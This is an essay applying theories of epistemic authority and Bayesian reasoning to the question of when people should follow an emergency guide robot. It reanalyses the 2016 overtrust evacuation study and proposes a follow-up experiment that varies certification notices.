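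According to Sperber and colleagues, a good informant has to be both competent and benevolent. Competence varies by topic, and keeping track of this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. They form these impressions quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people judged how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated strongly (0.73) with judgements made without a time limit. This shows that first impressions are stable, but not that they are accurate.

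Some psychologists think people automatically believe what they are told and need spare attention to doubt it, but their experiments are a poor reason to think that people in a fire can't help believing a robot. Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meanings of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. If this happened with all guidance, people distracted by smoke and an alarm would believe whatever a robot told them. But Sperber and colleagues point out that learning that an unfamiliar word did not mean "star" made no difference to the participants. In later experiments with statements whose falsehood mattered more, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. In a fire, it matters a great deal whether an escape route is the right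 one.

### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

A visitor who has decided that the robot is a better judge of exits than they are still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives us a reason that replaces our other reasons rather than adding to them. She compares this to stopping at a red light. Drivers who accept the law's authority still know that they are in a hurry, but they don't weigh that against the light.

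In a review of *Epistemic Authority*, Baril reports that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so the view applies to a guide robot. A visitor who accepted the robot as an authority would have the same reason to believe it whichever exit it pointed to.

Zagzebski does not recommend deferring to every source. One condition that justifies deference is that the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines being conscientious as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth. A visitor who runs after the robot in a panic has made no such judgement, even if the robot turns out to be an excellent guide.

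Her main argument, taken from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that people who mix their own judgement with a better one get worse results. She illustrates it with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest. Rats learn to predict green every time, and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time. In the same way, people who sometimes overrule a better guide will do worse on those occasions.

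Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that people could get the rats' results without setting anything aside, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs their other reasons. She also denies that always following is the best policy, because people would do better if they followed the authority except when they knew it was wrong.

Zagzebski allows some exceptions. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient may trust the doctor's authority less than their own belief that this is far too many. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the instruction as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know. Doing so means weighing the doctor's word against other evidence, which Zagzebski's view was supposed to rule out.

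Lackey is right that well-chosen exceptions help, but often they help only a little. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time, and on one trip in ten its user can see daylight through an open door and would choose correctly alone 99% of the time. Overruling the robot on those trips raises the user's success rate from 90% to 90.9%. But if on another tenth of trips the user only imagines seeing daylight and is right half the time, overruling the robot on those trips too lowers the success rate to 86.9%. Raz's argument is therefore good practical advice for people who can't tell when they know better.

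Some of Lackey's other objections are harder to answer. If every authority's word replaces all other reasons, a person has no way to choose between two authorities who disagree. The Tupolev's crew faced this problem over Überlingen, and the rule that TCAS takes priority solves it by ranking the two sources beforehand. Lackey also warns that people who rely wholly on an authority stop gathering their own evidence, so they have none to use if they later reject the authority. A visitor who follows a robot without looking at the signs won't know another way out if it stops at a dead end.

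Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence for us to weigh, as a jury weighs the testimony of expert witnesses. She expects advisers to be able to answer questions. In her example, a cancer specialist tells a patient his diagnosis purely on a colleague's word, without knowing anything about the test results. Lackey thinks the specialist should not assert the diagnosis, even though it is true and the specialist may know it, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A robot that can only repeat "this way" is therefore a poor adviser, however good its directions are. But the ability to explain matters less in a fire than in a clinic. Baril suggests that understanding the reasons for our moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well, but few people would say the same of our beliefs about where a fire exit is.

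Philosophers still disagree about whether we should replace our own reasons with an authority's. *Preemptive Authority* (2021) defends replacement and argues that, on this view, we cannot reject an expert's judgement simply because it is outrageous. The paper acknowledges that most philosophers have the opposite intuition, for example about an expert who predicts that it will rain millstones tomorrow. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) presents a new objection, meant to work against modified versions of the view too. *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that we should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to our own or replacing ours with them.

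*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgement causes particular trouble when a person already agrees with the authority. A calculation shows one reason. Suppose only one of two exits is safe, the robot picks it 90% of the time, and the visitor's memory is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the robot. If both indicate the left exit, the odds that it is safe are 9 × 4, or 36 to 1, so the visitor should be about 97% confident. A visitor who replaced their own reasons with the robot's direction would be only 90% confident.

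If the visitor's memory conflicts with the robot's direction, the odds are 9 to 4 in the robot's favour, so a visitor who weighs both should still follow the robot. The two philosophical accounts lead to different actions only when the visitor's own evidence is stronger than the robot's direction. Since a visitor may have such evidence, the rest of this section assumes that people should weigh their own evidence.

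### The weight of a certificate

Goldman measures the weight of an expert's opinion by dividing the probability that the expert would hold it if it were true by the probability that the expert would hold it if it were false. We can weigh a certificate the same way. We call a guide properly certified if a competent body has tested it for evacuating people from this kind of building and the result still holds. A visitor can't directly see whether a robot guide is properly certified, but may see a certificate on its side.

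Suppose, for illustration, that half of all guide robots are properly certified, and that 72% of these display a certificate. Of the other robots, 8% display one that has expired, covers something else or is fake. A properly certified robot is then nine times as likely as another robot to display a certificate, and seeing one raises a visitor's confidence that the robot is properly certified from 50% to 90%.

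A missing certificate is evidence too. In this example, 28% of the properly certified robots and 92% of the others display no certificate, so a visitor who looks for one and finds none should lower their confidence from 50% to 23%. But if hardly any properly certified robots displayed a certificate, its absence would be very weak evidence.

A second certificate may add much less than the first. Goldman makes this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. A second certifier that approved every robot the first had approved would also add nothing. If the second certifier's opinion were independent and had the same weight as the first's, the odds that a robot is good would rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 99%. Suppose instead that the second certifier copies the first certifier half the time and otherwise runs its own tests,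 which pass 90% of good robots and 10% of bad ones. Its approval would then raise the odds to only about 16:1.

The certifier's interests also affect how much weight its approval deserves. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been testing better drugs. But if 38% of their drugs also deserved an unfavourable report, and every unfavourable report was deserved, the companies' reports would have avoided an unfavourable conclusion for all the good drugs and 87% of the bad ones. A company report without an unfavourable conclusion would then give a reader almost no more reason than before to think the drug was good.

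### A rule for when to follow

The visitor can combine all this with what they know about their own way out. Let *c* be the probability that the guide is properly certified. The guide's direction is right with probability *a* if it is properly certified, and with a lower probability *b* if it isn't. The visitor's own route is safe with probability *q*.

The chance that the guide is right is *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*. If a mistake costs the same either way, the visitor should follow the guide when this is greater than *q*. Rearranging gives the rule:

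*follow if c > (q − b) / (a − b)*

The rule matters only when *q* lies between *b* and *a*. If the visitor's own route is worse than even an uncertified guide's, they should follow the guide whatever they think about its certification. If their route is better than a properly certified guide's, they should never follow the guide.

In an example with invented numbers, a properly certified guide is right 98% of the time, any other guide is right 60% of the time, and the visitor's own route is safe 80% of the time. The threshold is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60), or about 0.526, so the visitor should follow the guide if they are more than 52.6% confident that it is properly certified.

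Suppose the visitor starts out 90% confident that the guide is certified, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the way to a meeting room, the guide makes a navigation error that is five times as likely from an uncertified guide. The odds fall to 1.8 to 1, or 64.3%, so the visitor should still follow it out of a fire. Then someone reports that the guide is broken, which is ten times as likely if the guide is uncertified. The odds fall to 0.18 to 1, or 15.3%, and the visitor should take their own route. A visitor who started out only 60% confident should stop following the guide after the navigation error alone.

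| What the visitor has to go on | Chance that the guide is properly certified | Chance that its direction is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs of certification | 0.900 | 0.94 | Follow |
| The same signs and a navigation error | 0.643 | 0.84 | Follow |
| The same signs, the error and a report that the guide is broken | 0.153 | 0.66 | Own route |
| Weaker signs of certification | 0.600 | 0.83 | Follow |
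| The weaker signs and a navigation error | 0.231 | 0.69 | Own route |

The example assumes that the earlier error is evidence only about whether the robot is properly certified, so a properly certified robot that got lost on the way to the meeting room is still right 98% of the time in a fire. This may be false, because the robot could have passed every test last month and damaged a sensor this morning. If the error means that even a properly certified robot is now right less than about 91% of the time, a visitor who is 64.3% confident should take their own route.

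The example also treats the error and the report as separate pieces of evidence. If the person who called the robot broken was only reacting to the error the visitor had already seen, counting both would count the same evidence twice. Counting only the report would leave the visitor 47.4% confident, which is just below the threshold, so they should still take their own route.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally dangerous. If a wrong turn behind the robot is twice as dangerous as a mistake on the visitor's own route, the threshold rises from 52.6% to 78.9%, and the visitor should stop following after the first error. If instead a mistake on the visitor's own route is twice as dangerous, perhaps because that route leads towards the fire, the visitor should follow the robot even if there is only a tiny chance that it is properly certified.

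Nobody could do these calculations in a smoky corridor, but evacuation planners could do them in advance and tell staff whether the robot or the signs take priority.

### The case for an institutional reading of the 2016 experiment

The rule suggests a more charitable explanation of why everyone in the main study of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* followed the robot. They may have been deferring to the institution behind it. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and stood in a university building, where most people would expect somebody to be responsible for fire safety. An alarm was sounding, which fit the label, and participants had little time to find out more.

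Some of the participants' later explanations fit this reading. According to the researchers' column in Communications of the ACM, most said they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because it would not or could not be programmed to lead people astray. The second reason is about the people responsible for the robot. However, the column doesn't separate the two reasons, and participants may have thought of them only when asked.

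The institutional reading can also explain why the earlier failure made no visible difference. In the example above, the navigation error lowers the visitor's confidence by more than 25 percentage points, but the visitor should still follow the robot. Thirteen people who reasoned this way would all follow the robot after seeing the error, and so would thirteen others who had seen no error.

The belief that someone had tested the robot could also help to explain why people stopped following a faulty robot in the virtual office building but not in the real corridor. No building manager or safety officer had approved the virtual robot, and people who play computer games are used to characters who mislead them. Participants may therefore have begun with less confidence in the virtual robot, so a single error was enough to make them stop following it. This is speculative, because nobody asked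 either group how likely it was that someone had tested the robot.

### The case against it

Participants had weak evidence that anybody had approved the robot for use in a fire. Nothing in the published accounts suggests they saw a certificate, and anyone could have made the robot's label. They also knew the researchers were testing the robot's ability to guide people. Researchers test a prototype because they don't yet know how well it works, so seeing the robot in a university study was a reason to expect mistakes.

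The belief that nobody would program a robot to lead people astray is also not enough to justify following one, because it concerns what Sperber and colleagues call benevolence and not competence. A university with good intentions may still build a robot that gets lost. The 2016 researchers make a similar point in their column, that people may mistake a malfunctioning robot's actions for a direct reflection of its developer's intentions.

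Participants who wanted to defer to an institution could instead have followed the standard emergency evacuation sign, which the column says conflicted with the robot's directions. Most people have far better grounds for trusting exit signs than for trusting an unfamiliar robot. An exit sign doesn't show where the fire is, so someone could reasonably think that the robot had newer information. But many participants missed the sign, so they can't have compared the two.

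They also knew at least one way out, the one they had just come in by. How much this counts against following the robot depends on how safe they thought that route was, which the researchers did not measure. A participant who saw smoke in the hallway and thought the way back had only a 50% chance of being safe should have followed any robot that was right more than half the time. Given the accuracy figures in the example, a participant who was 95% sure the way back was safe should have used it unless they were at least 92% confident that the robot was properly certified.

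Following the robot is harder to defend for the people who heard that it had broken down. According to the column, the experimenter told them "The robot is broken again", and "again" suggests that it failed often. With the example's figures, a visitor who had seen an error and heard such a report could reasonably keep following the robot only if they had started out more than 98% confident in it. Following it was over-trust unless participants thought that somebody had repaired it or that the way back was dangerous.

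The dark room is the clearest case, because the robot's direction looked wrong. Suppose a visitor is 94% confident that the robot is right before looking where it is pointing, and that a wrong direction is 40 times as likely as a right one to lead to a dark room with furniture across the entrance. After seeing the room, the visitor's confidence should fall to 28%. Even a real certificate from a fire authority would not justify squeezing past the couch. Only a strict form of replacement could justify that, and Zagzebski's example of the pills suggests that she would make an exception here. Two of the six people who faced the dark room went in, so at least some people followed the robot further than deference to an institution could justify.

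The institutional reading is therefore plausible for the main study but weak for the other versions. Even in the main study, it shows at most that participants could have had good reasons to follow the robot. A participant who followed it because it was bright and close, without thinking about who had approved it, did what a reasonable person might have done, but for different reasons.

### An experiment that varies the institution

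Researchers could find out how many people defer to the institution by repeating the corridor experiment and changing only what participants learn about who approved the robot. The robot would look the same, take the same wrong turn on the way to the meeting room and point to the same back exit in the smoke.

Participants would pass one of three notices at the building's entrance. The first would state that the city's fire authority had tested the robot for evacuations in this building. The second would state that the same authority had tested the robot's battery for electrical safety. The third would state that the robot was awaiting inspection. The researchers would need the authority's permission and have to explain the deception afterwards.

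If people follow the robot because it is in front of them and pointing, the notices should make little difference. If they defer to the institution, more people should follow the robot after the first notice than after the third. The second notice would show whether they defer sensibly, because it also carries the fire authority's name, but a safe battery gives people little reason to trust the robot's directions. If as many people follow the robot after the second notice as after the first, they are responding to the name and not to what the authority tested.

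If 95% of people followed the robot after the first notice and 60% after the third, the researchers would need just under 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If nearly everybody followed the robot in all three groups, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the dark room, where the reasonable choice is to refuse to follow the robot, regardless of the notice. If the first notice made many more people follow the robot there, that would mean certification can make over-trust worse.

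The researchers would also need to know what participants believed, but asking them just before the alarm might make them think about the robot more carefully than usual. They could stop a separate group at the door of the meeting room and ask how likely it was that someone had tested the robot for fires, and how safe it would be to leave the way they had come in. These answers would give rough values for *c* and *q*. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the people who met the smoke what the notice had said. If most of them had not read it, the experiment would show little about deference, even if all of them had followed the robot.
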